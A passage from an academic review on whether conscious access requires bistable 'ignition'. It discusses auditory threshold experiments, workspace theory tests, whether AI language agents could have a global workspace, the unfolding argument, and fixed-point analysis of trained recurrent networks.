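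- In the bifurcation model, activity on each trial comes from one of two bell curves. The low one stays at the level for noise alone, and louder sounds make the high one more likely.

If β is the probability of the high state, d the distance between the two means, and σ the standard deviation within each state, the variance in the bifurcation model is

σ² + β(1 − β)d².

For a fixed d, this is greatest at β = 0.5, where the same sound leads to either state equally often.

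Sergent and colleagues fitted the models separately for each person and each 30-millisecond window. They fitted them on four fifths of the trials and tested them on the rest, so a more flexible model had no automatic advantage. In the active session, the unimodal model did best for the first 250 milliseconds. For most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds, there was a more than 95 percent probability that the bifurcation model was the best fit for more people than any other model. The unimodal model then did best again until about 900 milliseconds.

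The state that the model assigned to each trial also predicted whether the person would report hearing the sound, even though the model was fitted without those reports. Given one heard and one unheard trial, the model ranked the heard one higher more than 75 percent of the time. Between 300 and 400 milliseconds, activity rose with loudness on heard trials but barely depended on it on unheard trials.

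In the passive session, variance still peaked at intermediate loudness after about 300 milliseconds. When asked at random moments what was on their mind, participants named the sound 19 percent of the time. Activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds predicted these answers better than chance. The late response is therefore unlikely to come only from deciding what to report.

Strong activity in the motor, premotor and supplementary motor areas appeared only in the active session, while activity in the temporal and inferior prefrontal cortex continued in both. Sergent and colleagues call this smaller network a "global playground", which decision-making areas join when there is a task. They caution that the apparent prefrontal activity might be temporal activity that the method mislocated, since scalp recordings locate sources poorly.

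"Bifurcation" here means that trials split into two groups. The models describe each time window separately and have no equations for how activity changes over time, so they can't show whether the high state sustains itself. The split had ended by about 700 milliseconds, although participants in the active session waited at least two seconds to respond. This is more consistent with a state ended by adaptation than with the long plateau in Klatzmann and colleagues' macaque model. However, the researchers had filtered out signals slower than 0.4 Hz, which would weaken a plateau lasting several seconds.

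Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024), in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, found a similar early step for masked faces. A signal at 250 to 300 milliseconds rose sharply around the visibility threshold even when participants were only watching for a green ring. A later, sustained pattern appeared only when they reported the faces. The comparison used averages over trials, so the early step could come from switching between two states or from a steep but continuous response.

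### Guesses and lapses of attention

Guessing can create two clusters in people's answers, because someone who is unsure may say "nothing" on one trial and "something" on the next. Preparing these answers could also split late brain activity into two clusters. This is unlikely to explain the results of Sergent and colleagues, because participants in the passive session had no answer about the sound to prepare.

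Lapses of attention are harder to exclude. If people miss a fixed 20 percent of sounds at every level because their minds wander, mixing the two kinds of trial adds 0.16d² to the variance. Because the distance d grows with loudness, fixed lapses would make the variance greatest for the loudest sounds, so they don't explain the peak near threshold.

If fluctuating attention shifts the threshold, a steep response with one stable state could produce both the two clusters and the peak in variance. Without a task, the peak moved from between −9 and −7 decibels to between −7 and −5, which Sergent and colleagues attribute to reduced attention. If changes in attention between trials shifted the threshold by a similar amount, people would hear a sound between the two thresholds on attentive trials and miss it on others. They would hear sounds well above both thresholds and miss sounds well below both,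 whether or not they were attentive.

The model comparison did not include a steep response to variable input. In the unimodal model, the standard deviation is a straight-line function of the mean, so it can't peak in the middle while the mean keeps rising. The results therefore rule out a simple graded response more convincingly than they rule out a steep one with variable input.

Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring attention before each sound and comparing only trials with nearly equal attention. Two clusters should remain if the network is bistable and internal noise decides the outcome. If the network has a single state that responds steeply to input, the clusters should merge as the remaining variation in input shrinks. The test depends on how accurately attention is measured.

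### Where weak signals disappear

Recordings along the visual pathway show how much the input to a possible ignition stage varies. Van Vugt and colleagues divided average activity on missed trials by average activity on detected trials. For the circles that were hardest to detect, this ratio was 46 percent in V1 and 14 percent in V4, so some of the signal was lost before V1 and more was lost between V1 and V4. For circles of intermediate difficulty, missed trials lost little more signal between V1 and V4, but the ratio fell from 62 percent in V4 to 33 percent in the prefrontal cortex.

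The researchers then bypassed the eye by stimulating V1 with five brief electrical pulses, which can make a monkey see a flash of light. V4 activity on missed trials was 16 percent of its level on detected trials for weak currents, 42 percent for intermediate currents and 83 percent for strong currents. A signal that starts in V1 can therefore still be lost before V4, and a strong signal can reach V4 and still go unreported.

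Signs of the brain's state before the stimulus, including pupil size and the power of several brain rhythms, predicted detection only modestly. The best combination of these signs ranked a detected trial above a missed one about 59 percent of the time. The researchers also found two separate influences. One raised baseline firing and made false alarms more likely, while the other helped signals reach higher areas without much effect on false alarms. In an attractor model, the first would bring the network closer to its threshold and the second would strengthen its input. In an accumulator, the first could change the starting point and the second could change the drift.

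To explain the data, van Vugt and colleagues simulated a thalamic relay and four cortical areas. Strong loops between the parietal and frontal areas let activity above a threshold sustain itself. The model reproduced the progressive loss of weak signals and the small late increase in visual cortex activity on detected trials.

But these data don't require two stable states. For the easiest circles, V4 activity was 17 percent lower on misses than on hits, and prefrontal activity was 78 percent lower. The single unit with w = 0.4 has only one stable state at any input, yet it can turn a similarly small drop in input into a large drop in activity. Lowering its input by 17 percent, from 0.31 to 0.257, lowers its rate from 0.75 to 0.13. The comparison is rough because V4 is not the prefrontal cortex's only source of input, but a large drop in average activity is not enough to identify an attractor.

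False alarms are a better test. In the model, noise sometimes ignites the frontal area when there is no stimulus. Each ignition is abrupt, but the timing varies, so the average across trials is a gradual ramp like the one in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. An accumulator would instead produce a noisy ramp on each trial. Aligning trials to the steepest rise in each could help distinguish the two, if the recordings are precise enough to separate real single-trial jumps from noise.

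The monkeys' prefrontal activity may also have reflected preparation for an eye movement. Fang, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex*, reduced this problem in six patients with electrodes inside the brain. The patients saw a faint grating on some trials and missed it on others, but did not learn which eye movement would report this until about 600 milliseconds later. Prefrontal activity on seen and unseen trials still diverged at about 200 to 300 milliseconds. The activity then kept changing instead of simply settling into one fixed pattern.

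The decisive loop may extend beyond the prefrontal cortex. *The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex* combined recordings from mice with a small network model. In the model, the late V1 activity that was related to the animal's report depended on the prefrontal cortex, but the prefrontal signal acted only through the posterior parietal cortex, which could block it. Recording from the prefrontal cortex alone could therefore miss the stage that decides the outcome.

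### Sustained activity and the missing response at offset

Near-threshold stimuli let experimenters compare seen and unseen trials, while a clearly visible stimulus that stays on the screen lets them test whether activity lasts as long as the percept and what happens when the stimulus disappears. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in *Nature*, testing predictions that supporters of both theories had specified in advance with neutral researchers. The 256 participants saw stimuli for different lengths of time while the researchers measured brain activity with functional MRI, MEG or electrodes inside the brain.

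Sustained responses in occipital and lateral temporal areas reflected how long the stimulus lasted. Workspace theory predicted a new ignition when the stimulus disappeared, but the consortium generally did not find one. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that insensitive measurements can't explain the missing ignition, because other areas responded clearly to the offset and the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly to the onset.

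In their reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, workspace theorists count the brief response after stimulus onset as a success for the theory, because it occurred within the predicted window of 200 to 800 milliseconds and did not depend on how long the stimulus lasted.

That result fits the theory's description of ignition as an event, but it fits Dehaene and Changeux's 2005 network less well, where the ignited assembly kept firing until a long stimulus ended. To respond only briefly to a long stimulus, the network would need stronger adaptation or some other process that ends ignition while the input continues.

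*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* describes planned experiments in monkeys and mice for which workspace theory makes no strong prediction about stimulus offset. The animals have no reason to attend to the stimulus disappearing, so they may not notice it. According to the protocol, researchers might decode the content well on some trials and only at chance on others, depending on whether the animal noticed the offset.

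This explanation is plausible, since people often fail to notice irrelevant changes. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because a response at offset would support the theory and its absence would not count against it. An experiment in which participants report the offset on some blocks and ignore it on others would be more informative. If even noticed offsets produced no ignition, inattention could not explain its absence.

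The missing offset response is weaker evidence against bistability itself. When the input to a bistable unit ends, its high state can continue or decay, but the equation does not produce a second upward jump. To predict a response at offset, one must also assume that the stimulus's disappearance enters the workspace as new content. The experiment also used only clearly visible stimuli, so it did not test whether borderline stimuli lead to two outcomes.

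### Do graded reports refute bistability?

People sometimes report partial or intermediate percepts, which seems to conflict with an all-or-none process. Noel, Faivre and colleagues (2019), in *Multisensory perceptual awareness*, examined this with faint lights and beeps presented together. They built four networks, each with an auditory node, a visual node and a multisensory node that received input from both. The networks differed only in whether the multisensory node sent feedback to both sensory nodes, one or neither. The researchers treated this feedback as the basis of ignition.

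Each simulated reaction time was 300 milliseconds minus 10 milliseconds for each unit of area under the multisensory node's activity curve. Average reaction times to a combined light and beep were 256 milliseconds without feedback, 244 with feedback to one sense and 235 with feedback to both.

A second simulation included all the feedback connections and used thresholds on peak activity to determine which parts counted as perceived. Reaction times averaged 193 milliseconds when both parts counted as perceived, 229 when one did, and 283 when neither did. The pattern held on average across 625 combinations of settings.

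Noel and colleagues then tested 29 people for about ten hours each. A faint light, beep or both appeared near one hand, and 600 milliseconds later a vibration followed on the left or right index finger. Participants pressed a key on the side of the vibration, then reported which cue, if any, they had noticed. The researchers divided reaction times after cues on the same side as the vibration by those after cues on the opposite side, so a lower ratio means the cue had a stronger effect. The ratio was 0.86 when people noticed both parts of a combined cue, 0.91 when they noticed one and 0.96 when they noticed neither.

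The intermediate result could arise even if the light and the beep each enter the workspace fully or not at all. People could then perceive neither, one or both, which gives three levels. The ratio was about 0.86 when people noticed a cue that was only a light, and about 0.93 when they noticed one that was only a beep. A mixture of trials on which people fully perceived just the light or just the beep could therefore also average 0.91.

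Although Noel and colleagues based the networks on all-or-none theories, the networks have no second stable state without external input. Even with the multisensory node at its maximum of 1, the auditory node would receive an input of at most 7, but it needs at least 8 to reach half its maximum. Its activity would settle near 0.2 or lower, the multisensory node would then weaken, and both would return to rest. The simulations show that thresholds and feedback can coexist with graded reaction times, but they do not test an attractor model.

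A bistable network could also produce graded behavior. In the bifurcation model of Sergent and colleagues, activity in the high state grows with loudness, so people could hear some sounds more clearly than others. A stronger input also pushes a bistable unit past its tipping point sooner, so reaction times could vary smoothly even though the switch itself is all-or-none.

Noel and colleagues argue that access may be all-or-none while experience is graded. They acknowledge that their evidence for graded experience depends on the assumption that faster responses reflect a richer experience. Their result does not show whether access to a single content has two stable states.

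A single cluster of activity at threshold would be stronger evidence against bistability if the recordings were precise enough and came from the areas that supposedly ignite. An equal mix of two bell curves with the same spread has only one peak when their means are no more than two standard deviations apart, so a noisy recording can make two states look like one.

### Predictions that remain untested

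Dehaene presented conscious access as a phase transition in a 2026 lecture at the Collège de France, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*. Hysteresis would be evidence that the transition is discontinuous, but none of the experiments above looked for it. Researchers could test for it by slowly strengthening and then weakening a stimulus while recording late activity, and repeating the test with slower changes. If late activity still switched on at a higher stimulus strength than it switched off, that would support bistability, although researchers would also have to rule out that having just seen the stimulus makes it easier to recognize.

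These studies also did not test the effect of a late disturbance. Van Vugt and colleagues stimulated V1 to start a response, not to interrupt one. An inhibitory pulse ends the high state of a bistable unit only if it lasts longer than a critical duration, whereas slightly lengthening the pulse would only slightly lower the total in an accumulator that has not reached its bound. Suppressing frontal or parietal activity for different lengths of time, starting about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, could show which pattern the brain follows.

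Persistence also needs to be tested without a delayed report. Sergent and colleagues used vowels of one duration, so their results can't show whether the high state lasts equally long after short and long sounds. Varying duration and loudness separately in a passive session would test this and help distinguish an attractor from a leaky accumulator.

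## Does an all-or-none criterion require a self-sustaining state?

If experiments showed that the cortex has no second stable state, workspace theorists would have to decide whether this ruled out ignition itself or only one explanation of it. The same question arises for artificial systems, because a program can abruptly admit a content to a shared workspace without self-sustaining activity.

Researchers disagree. On a functional view, any sharp, competitive entry into a shared workspace counts as ignition, however the system produces it. On a mechanistic view, ignition is a process in which activity feeds back on itself and grows, so a system without that process does not ignite, whatever its outputs. On a graded view, a content can be available to more or fewer parts of a system, so theorists should weaken or drop the all-or-none criterion.

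### Entry judged by its function

On the functional view, a mental state is defined by what it does. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, give the example of a heart, which counts as a heart because it pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle or titanium. If the workspace matters because it selects and shares information, any mechanism that does this should be enough. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, similarly treat selection by attention as the key to conscious access.

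Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, apply the functional view to language agents, programs that store observations, beliefs and plans as text and process them with a language model. They argue that if workspace theory is correct, such agents could easily be made conscious. By "conscious" they mean having experiences that feel like something, and they consider it uncontroversial that a system meeting their conditions would have conscious access.

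They describe ignition as a specific hypothesis about how human brains admit contents to the workspace, and they leave it out of their conditions. They choose those conditions by considering what the workspace is useful for, which in their view is picking out important information, keeping an agent's picture of the world coherent, coordinating specialized processes and helping to correct errors. They doubt that any of these functions requires the nonlinear neuronal activation seen in ignition. Their conditions require parallel modules whose representations compete to enter a workspace, which maintains and manipulates the winning representations and broadcasts them to "sufficiently many" modules.

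The agent they design for this purpose has separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. A competition function periodically selects the ten most salient observations and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that score highest for importance, relevance and recency. In one version, a second function ranks these 50 items alongside the current contents of the workspace and keeps the top 50.

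Entry into this workspace is all-or-none. The item ranked 50th enters whole and the item ranked 51st stays out, even if their scores are almost equal. The workspace's contents also depend on its history. An observation that ranks eleventh for salience cannot enter, but if it is already there, it can stay as long as it remains in the top 50. This history dependence comes from a stored list rather than from recurrent excitation, as it would in a bistable network.

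The argument from usefulness is convincing as a claim about design, since a ranking can do the selecting. It is less convincing for the human brain, where ignition may be the only way to select. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also use a second method, which is to change one feature of a conscious system and ask whether it would still be conscious. They argue, for example, that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would be conscious of more, so a small capacity is not essential. They do not apply this method to ignition. If a person's percepts entered the workspace gradually over half a second, the person could still report them and reason about them, so it is hard to see why access would be lost. If that is right, sharp entry is unnecessary as well as insufficient.

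### Workspaces and recurrence in the indicator list

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini developed their conditions partly in response to an influential 2023 list of indicators of consciousness in AI. The list has four workspace indicators: specialized modules that can work in parallel; a limited-capacity workspace with selective attention; broadcast of the workspace's contents to all modules; and attention that depends on the system's current state, which lets the workspace use several modules in turn.

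None of these four indicators is ignition, and a system could have all of them without an abrupt jump in activity. According to the report that lists them, it is unclear whether the workspace needs the sustained loops found in the brain. The report describes a network with attractors as one way to limit capacity, because many different starting states end in the same attractor.

The list includes only a weak form of recurrence. One indicator, drawn from Victor Lamme's theory of recurrent processing, is that input modules use algorithmic recurrence, applying the same operation repeatedly to its own results. Broadcast to all modules also requires algorithmic recurrence, because the input modules have to process what the workspace sends back. The list does not require implementational recurrence, in which the same physical component processes a signal repeatedly.

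If ignition had the stricter requirement of implementational recurrence, the 2005 network of Dehaene and Changeux would, oddly, not ignite when an ordinary computer simulates it. Ordinary computers simulate neural networks without giving each neuron its own physical component.

The list and its follow-up are both based on the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues point out that not everyone accepts this. The assumption is easier to defend for conscious access in the narrow sense, because access is defined by what a content is available for.

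### Sharp entry that broadcasts nothing

A sharp response is easy to build. A step function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise is all-or-none, but it has no workspace and broadcasts nothing. A rule that picks the largest of ten numbers adds competition but still broadcasts nothing. The functional view therefore needs conditions on what else happens when the output jumps.

The content has to reach many systems that do different things, not just a large share of the modules. An objection that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss shows why. It describes a network of five neurons: two sensory neurons, one that controls ignition, one that processes the result, and one that moves a robotic limb. The processing neuron sends its signal to the limb neuron and back to both sensory neurons, so the signal reaches every module. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini agree that it is implausible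 that such a network is conscious, and suggest that it may lack something else, such as the capacity to think or to be an agent. For access, a simpler explanation is that the network has no reasoning or reporting for the content to be available to.

Competition matters because it lets a network select one signal over others. A switch wired to a hundred lamps responds sharply and has wide effects, but it selects nothing, because no other signal could have taken its place.

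The receiving systems also have to use the content. A signal copied to fifty modules is not globally available if they all ignore it. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes an experiment that addresses this in an artificial agent by measuring the sudden rise in workspace activity and the extent of broadcast, then reducing the workspace's capacity to test whether both decline along with the agent's accuracy on tasks. Deleting a single content would be a more specific test. If the deletion changed only one module's behavior, the content was not globally available.

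Without such tests, a measure of sharpness is easy to overinterpret. *The Ignition Index* (2026) introduces a score for abrupt, ignition-like changes inside language models and cautions that a high score is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness.

The condition of use also makes duration relevant again, because a content that guides several steps of reasoning has to remain available until the last step. Some part of the system must therefore store it, but this does not require self-excitation, since a line of text in a file can store it too.

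### A process that amplifies and sustains itself

Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the workspace as a network of neurons that "amplifies and sustains" a selected representation and shares it across the cortex. On the mechanistic view, "ignition" refers to this process, so a ranking does not count as ignition even if it produces an equally sharp result.

The best argument for this view is that one process explains several findings. Recurrent excitation gives a network a threshold, keeps information about a brief stimulus available after the stimulus ends, and, together with inhibition, suppresses competing activity. In an engineered system, separate parts can produce these properties, so a designer can include one without the others. A threshold is therefore a reason to expect persistence or exclusion in a strongly recurrent network, but not in an engineered system with separate parts.

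Another argument for the mechanistic view is that the experiments connecting ignition with access all come from brains, which are full of recurrent circuits. Nobody has shown that the connection holds for a different mechanism with the same outward profile. But this caution applies to the mechanistic view too. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* that even a theory that was true of all vertebrates might not be true of every possible conscious system. Evidence from brains therefore cannot settle whether other systems need recurrent amplification.

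Even if the mechanistic view is right about what "ignition" means, a system that does not ignite could still have conscious access. Dehaene and Naccache call ignition a signature of access rather than part of its definition, and a signature that is reliable in brains can be absent in other systems that have access.

The view also needs a standard for how much self-sustaining activity is required. It should not require a permanent second state, because ignition ends by itself even in Dehaene and Changeux's 2005 network. Requiring only recurrent amplification may be too weak, since the circuit with balanced amplification has no threshold and always returns to rest.

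### Copying the loop into layers

The most serious challenge to the mechanistic view is that a network's loops can be removed without changing its output. In a feedforward network, signals pass through a series of layers and never return to an earlier one. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) explains how to convert a recurrent network into a feedforward one by giving each time step its own layer, a procedure called unrolling. The two networks are equivalent over any finite period.

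The self-exciting unit with w = 1 and a time constant τ of 20 milliseconds is simple enough to unroll by hand. Let each layer advance time by a tenth of τ, or 2 milliseconds, so that 40 layers cover 80 milliseconds. Layer k receives a rate r from the layer before it, along with the outside input I for its own time step, and passes on

0.9r + 0.1f(r + I).

The first layer starts from the resting rate of 0.007. The table shows what happens when a pulse of 0.3 reaches only the first few layers.

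| Layers that receive the pulse | Duration it represents | Rate after layer 40 | Rate the looped unit eventually reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 ms | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| 18 | 36 ms | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| 19 | 38 ms | 0.54 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 40 ms | 0.83 | 0.993 |
| 25 | 50 ms | 0.92 | 0.993 |

The threshold lies between 36 and 38 milliseconds, which matches the original unit's 37. With a pulse of 0.5, it lies between 16 and 18 milliseconds, compared with 16 for the original. A looped unit that updates every 2 milliseconds passes through exactly the same rates as the copy, because the arithmetic is the same.

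The copy even amplifies small differences. If two runs enter the last 20 layers at 0.49 and 0.51, they leave at about 0.36 and 0.64. Amplification can therefore build on its own results along a chain of layers, without a physical loop in which a layer excites itself.

In 2019, Doerig and colleagues used unrolling to argue against theories that tie consciousness to a system's causal structure. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) restates their unfolding argument. A feedforward network can have exactly the same input-output behavior as a system with feedback. Integrated information theory would count the original system as conscious because its integrated information, Φ, is above zero, and the feedforward copy as not conscious because its Φ is zero. Since both systems give the same reports, no experiment that relies on reports can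 show that the theory is right about this difference.

The argument was aimed mainly at integrated information theory, but it also counts against the claim that access requires a loop. If the copy makes a content available for the same reports and actions, it is difficult to deny that it has the same access during that period. Lamme's theory faces a similar problem if it requires physical loops, though Lamme has suggested that it can be read as requiring only algorithmic recurrence. The 40-layer copy has this weaker property because every layer applies the same operation.

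### What the copy loses

One reply is that the copy and the original are physically different. Chandaria and colleagues separate the computation a system performs from its intrinsic causal structure, and an unrolled network can perform the same computation as the original without having the same causal structure. Researchers could observe this difference directly by briefly disturbing a unit. In the original, the disturbance changes what the looped unit does later, whereas each unit in the copy acts only once. This answers the claim that the two systems are indistinguishable, but it leaves open whether the difference matters for access.

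A stronger reply for workspace theory is that the copy matches the original only for a limited time, which ends at the last layer. After a 38-millisecond pulse, the copy outputs 0.54 and stops, while the original continues to 0.993 and stays there. The copy also misses slow ignitions, because a pulse of 0.2 takes about 168 milliseconds to switch the original unit, more than twice the period that 40 layers can cover.

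Hysteresis across separate inputs also disappears in the copy. Suppose both systems have just responded to a strong pulse, and each then receives a new, steady input of 0.1. The original is already in its high state and stays at about 0.997, while the copy starts again from rest and ends at about 0.02. Only the original can respond to this input in two ways, depending on its history.

More layers would postpone these failures. Testing hysteresis with an input that rises and falls over two seconds would take 1,000 layers, and copying a 16-hour waking day would take almost 29 million. The unfolding argument is about what is possible in principle, so the size of the copy does not refute it. But because longer periods need more layers, a network of fixed depth cannot keep a content available indefinitely without storing something between runs.

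If the output of layer 40 were passed back to layer 1, the copy would respond to the input of 0.1 as the original does, but it would be recurrent again, with a loop 40 layers long. Storing that output in a file and reading it back at the start of the next run would have the same effect. Unrolling therefore shows that a threshold does not require a loop, but that persistence and hysteresis across inputs require some state to be carried over.

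### Availability by degrees

The functional and mechanistic views both assume that a content is either in the workspace or outside it. Schwitzgebel contrasts Dehaene's position, in which an ignited content becomes available to all the processes that could use it, with Daniel Dennett's idea of consciousness as "fame in the brain", which comes in degrees. On Dennett's view, many processes compete without a single workspace, and a content can influence some of them but not others.

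Some visual illusions support this view. People say that one object looks smaller than another of the same size, but when they reach for the objects, they open their fingers equally wide. Information about the true size is available for controlling the hand but apparently not for speech. People also use information from many sources that they cannot fully report when they adjust their posture, handle tools and play sports.

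Schwitzgebel sets out several replies open to defenders of ignition. They can treat such cases as exceptions, allow modules to exchange some information outside the workspace, or suppose that people sometimes fail to report an experience because it was too brief or subtle. The second reply works well for the illusion, because grip may depend on a local connection between vision and movement. In that case, the true size never competed for the workspace. Content that regularly reached about half of the systems for memory, speech, planning and action would be more damaging to the ignition view.

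In simulations of the cortex by Castro and colleagues, single areas switched abruptly while the number of ignited areas grew gradually. Availability across a whole network can therefore be graded even when each part switches abruptly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also allow for this, because they require broadcast to "sufficiently many" modules without giving a number.

Schwitzgebel notes that a sharp boundary around the workspace could explain why a state seems to be either conscious or not. Dropping the all-or-none criterion altogether would remove this explanation. If availability varies continuously, some contents will have no definite status, and researchers who claim that a system has access will have to say how much availability they mean.

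A weaker criterion that doesn't require a self-sustaining state would keep most of the benefit. Suppose a system has 20 modules that could use a content, and researchers present borderline inputs many times. Availability is close to all-or-none if nearly every content reaches either at most two modules or at least 18, and graded if the counts are spread evenly from 0 to 20. Researchers could apply this test to a brain model or a program without deciding whether anything in it sustains itself, as long as they also checked that the modules used what they received.

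## Fixed points in trained recurrent networks

Most of the bistable circuits described so far have two stable states because a modeler chose connections to produce them. In a trained network, a learning algorithm adjusts the connections until the network performs a task well. Even the network's designers may not know afterwards whether it has one stable state, two or hundreds. If training on ordinary tasks produces bistable networks, ignition could arise through learning without a modeler building it in.

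### How to find a fixed point

A network's state h is the list of its units' activities. From this state and the input x, a recurrent network computes its next state, F(h, x). A fixed point under a constant input is a state for which F(h, x) = h. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a way to find such states by measuring how fast the network moves. For a network that updates in steps, their measure becomes

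q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²,

where the bars stand for the length of the step. Because q is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else, an optimization program can start from any state and adjust it until q stops falling.

Running the network leads to its attractors but almost never to a saddle, which repels activity in at least one direction, whereas minimizing q finds both kinds of fixed point. Sussillo and Barak started the search from many states the network had visited during its task, since those are the regions that matter for its behavior.

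During the search for fixed points, the input has to stay constant at the value the network receives when it produces the behavior being explained. Sussillo and Barak also trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input that specified the frequency. The fixed point that explained each wave existed only under the input for that frequency.

The next step is to test each fixed point for stability using the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each unit on every unit one step later. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which disturbances in particular directions grow or shrink. The fixed point is stable if all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value.

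For the self-exciting unit with w = 1, updated every 2 milliseconds, the Jacobian is the single number 0.9 + 0.1s, where s is the slope of f. The Jacobian equals 1.15 at the middle fixed point, so disturbances there grow by 15 percent per step. It is about 0.91 at the low and high fixed points, so disturbances there die out.

### Slow points and missed attractors

The search can also stop at a slow point, where q is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak call such a point a ghost, and it often remains where two fixed points have just merged and vanished. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) defines ghosts more strictly, as slow points that attract activity from every direction except the one along which activity slowly drifts.

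A ghost, the slow region left where a fixed point has disappeared, can be mistaken for an attractor. If the input to the unit with w = 1 is only 0.0001 above the value at which the low state disappears, the rate stays near 0.11 for about three seconds before it climbs. With 2-millisecond steps, q falls to 5 × 10⁻¹¹ during this time, far below the 10⁻⁸ cutoff that *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) uses for approximate fixed points. One warning sign is that the eigenvalue at the slowest point is 1, whereas at an attractor it would be less than 1, and a longer simulation would show the state leaving.

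Trained networks are especially likely to have slow points. As *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) explains, a true fixed point holds a state forever, but training exposes a network only to finite durations. A slow point, or ghost, that holds the state for longer than a trial is therefore enough to perform the task.

A search can also miss fixed points, because q has many local minima and each run finds only one. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000 starting states. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six for each of two rhythms, all close to the average activity during that rhythm. Six may be enough to find a fixed point near a known rhythm, but not to count all the fixed points in a network. According to *How high dimensional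 neural dynamics are confined in phase space* (2024), the number of fixed points rises sharply when activity becomes chaotic. A search can therefore show that a network has at least two stable states, but not that it has only one.

Some attractors are not fixed points. In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025), a network trained on recordings of a neuron's voltage has a stable fixed point and a repeating cycle of 38 states that corresponds to the neuron's spikes. The network is bistable, but a search for zeros of q would find only one of its two attractors.

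Newer methods look for the whole boundary between basins, called the separatrix, instead of just the saddle on it. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (2025) trains a second network to compute a quantity that is zero exactly on this boundary. The method worked on trained recurrent networks with up to 64 dimensions. In an attractor model of ignition, a brief stimulus has to push the network's state across this boundary to cause ignition.

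### Eight memories and the saddles between them

The best-known example of the original method is a network of 1,000 units that stores three bits. Each of its three inputs is usually zero but occasionally carries a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs has to match the sign of the latest pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. The network must therefore be able to hold any of eight combinations of signs.

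After training, Sussillo and Barak ran the network through all the transitions between memories and started the search from 600 of the states it visited. They found 26 fixed points:

- Eight were stable, one for each combination.
- Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction.
- Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

To learn what the saddles do, they studied the transition in which the first bit changes from −1 to +1, increasing the pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. Weak pulses moved the network towards a saddle, but it then returned to the old memory. Stronger pulses brought it closer to the saddle, until one was strong enough to carry it past the saddle and into the new memory. The single self-exciting unit has the same kind of threshold, with the unstable state at 0.5 in place of the saddle.

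Nobody designed these eight attractors, because training specified only what the outputs should do. The network also had more saddles than it needed. Only 12 pairs of memories differ by a single bit, so one saddle for each would have been enough, but Sussillo and Barak found more than one saddle between some pairs of attractors.

### Which tasks produce several stable states

Attractors are well suited to the three-bit task, which requires a network to hold one of a few separate values for an unpredictable time. *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025) describes a similar solution in networks that compare two signals separated by a delay. Each signal moves the network to another attractor, and the attractor it occupies records what has happened so far. In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, a network trained to decide between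 two options likewise had two attractors, with a saddle between them.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses, which could have any strength, so the network had to remember continuous values. They found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points, rather than separate attractors. The network could hold almost any pair of values, with very slow drift.

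In *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021) tracked the number of stable states during training. They took states from a network's normal operation, ran the network from each one under the same constant input for up to 10,000 steps, and counted the different end states. Their score is this count divided by the number of starting states. With 200 starting states, the score is 0.005 if all reach the same end state and 0.01 if they reach two different ones.

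Most of the standard networks tested had only one stable state before training. In a task that required storing five numbers from a noisy sequence, the error began to fall only when the score began to rise. Agents trained to remember a cue while moving down a long corridor also had higher scores when they performed better.

The score overstates the number of attractors if activity drifts slowly, because two states on a sheet of slow points can still be far apart after thousands of steps. But Lambrechts and colleagues also found evidence that multistability helps learning. Before training, they adjusted networks to reach more distinct end states, a procedure they call warm-up. In a task that required recalling the first number in a sequence of up to 600 numbers, average errors after 50 passes through the training data were below 0.001 with warm-up and still above 0.5 without it.

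Warm-up did not help networks classify handwritten digits whose 784 pixels arrived one at a time in a scrambled order, and it made two of the standard network types worse. A long input therefore does not by itself make several stable states useful. Lambrechts and colleagues concluded that this task depends more on transient activity, and got good results on both kinds of task by warming up only half of each layer.

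### Neurons that are bistable by themselves

Designers can also build two stable states into each artificial neuron. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, gave each neuron an activity h that changes at every step according to

h_new = c h + (1 − c) tanh(u + a h).

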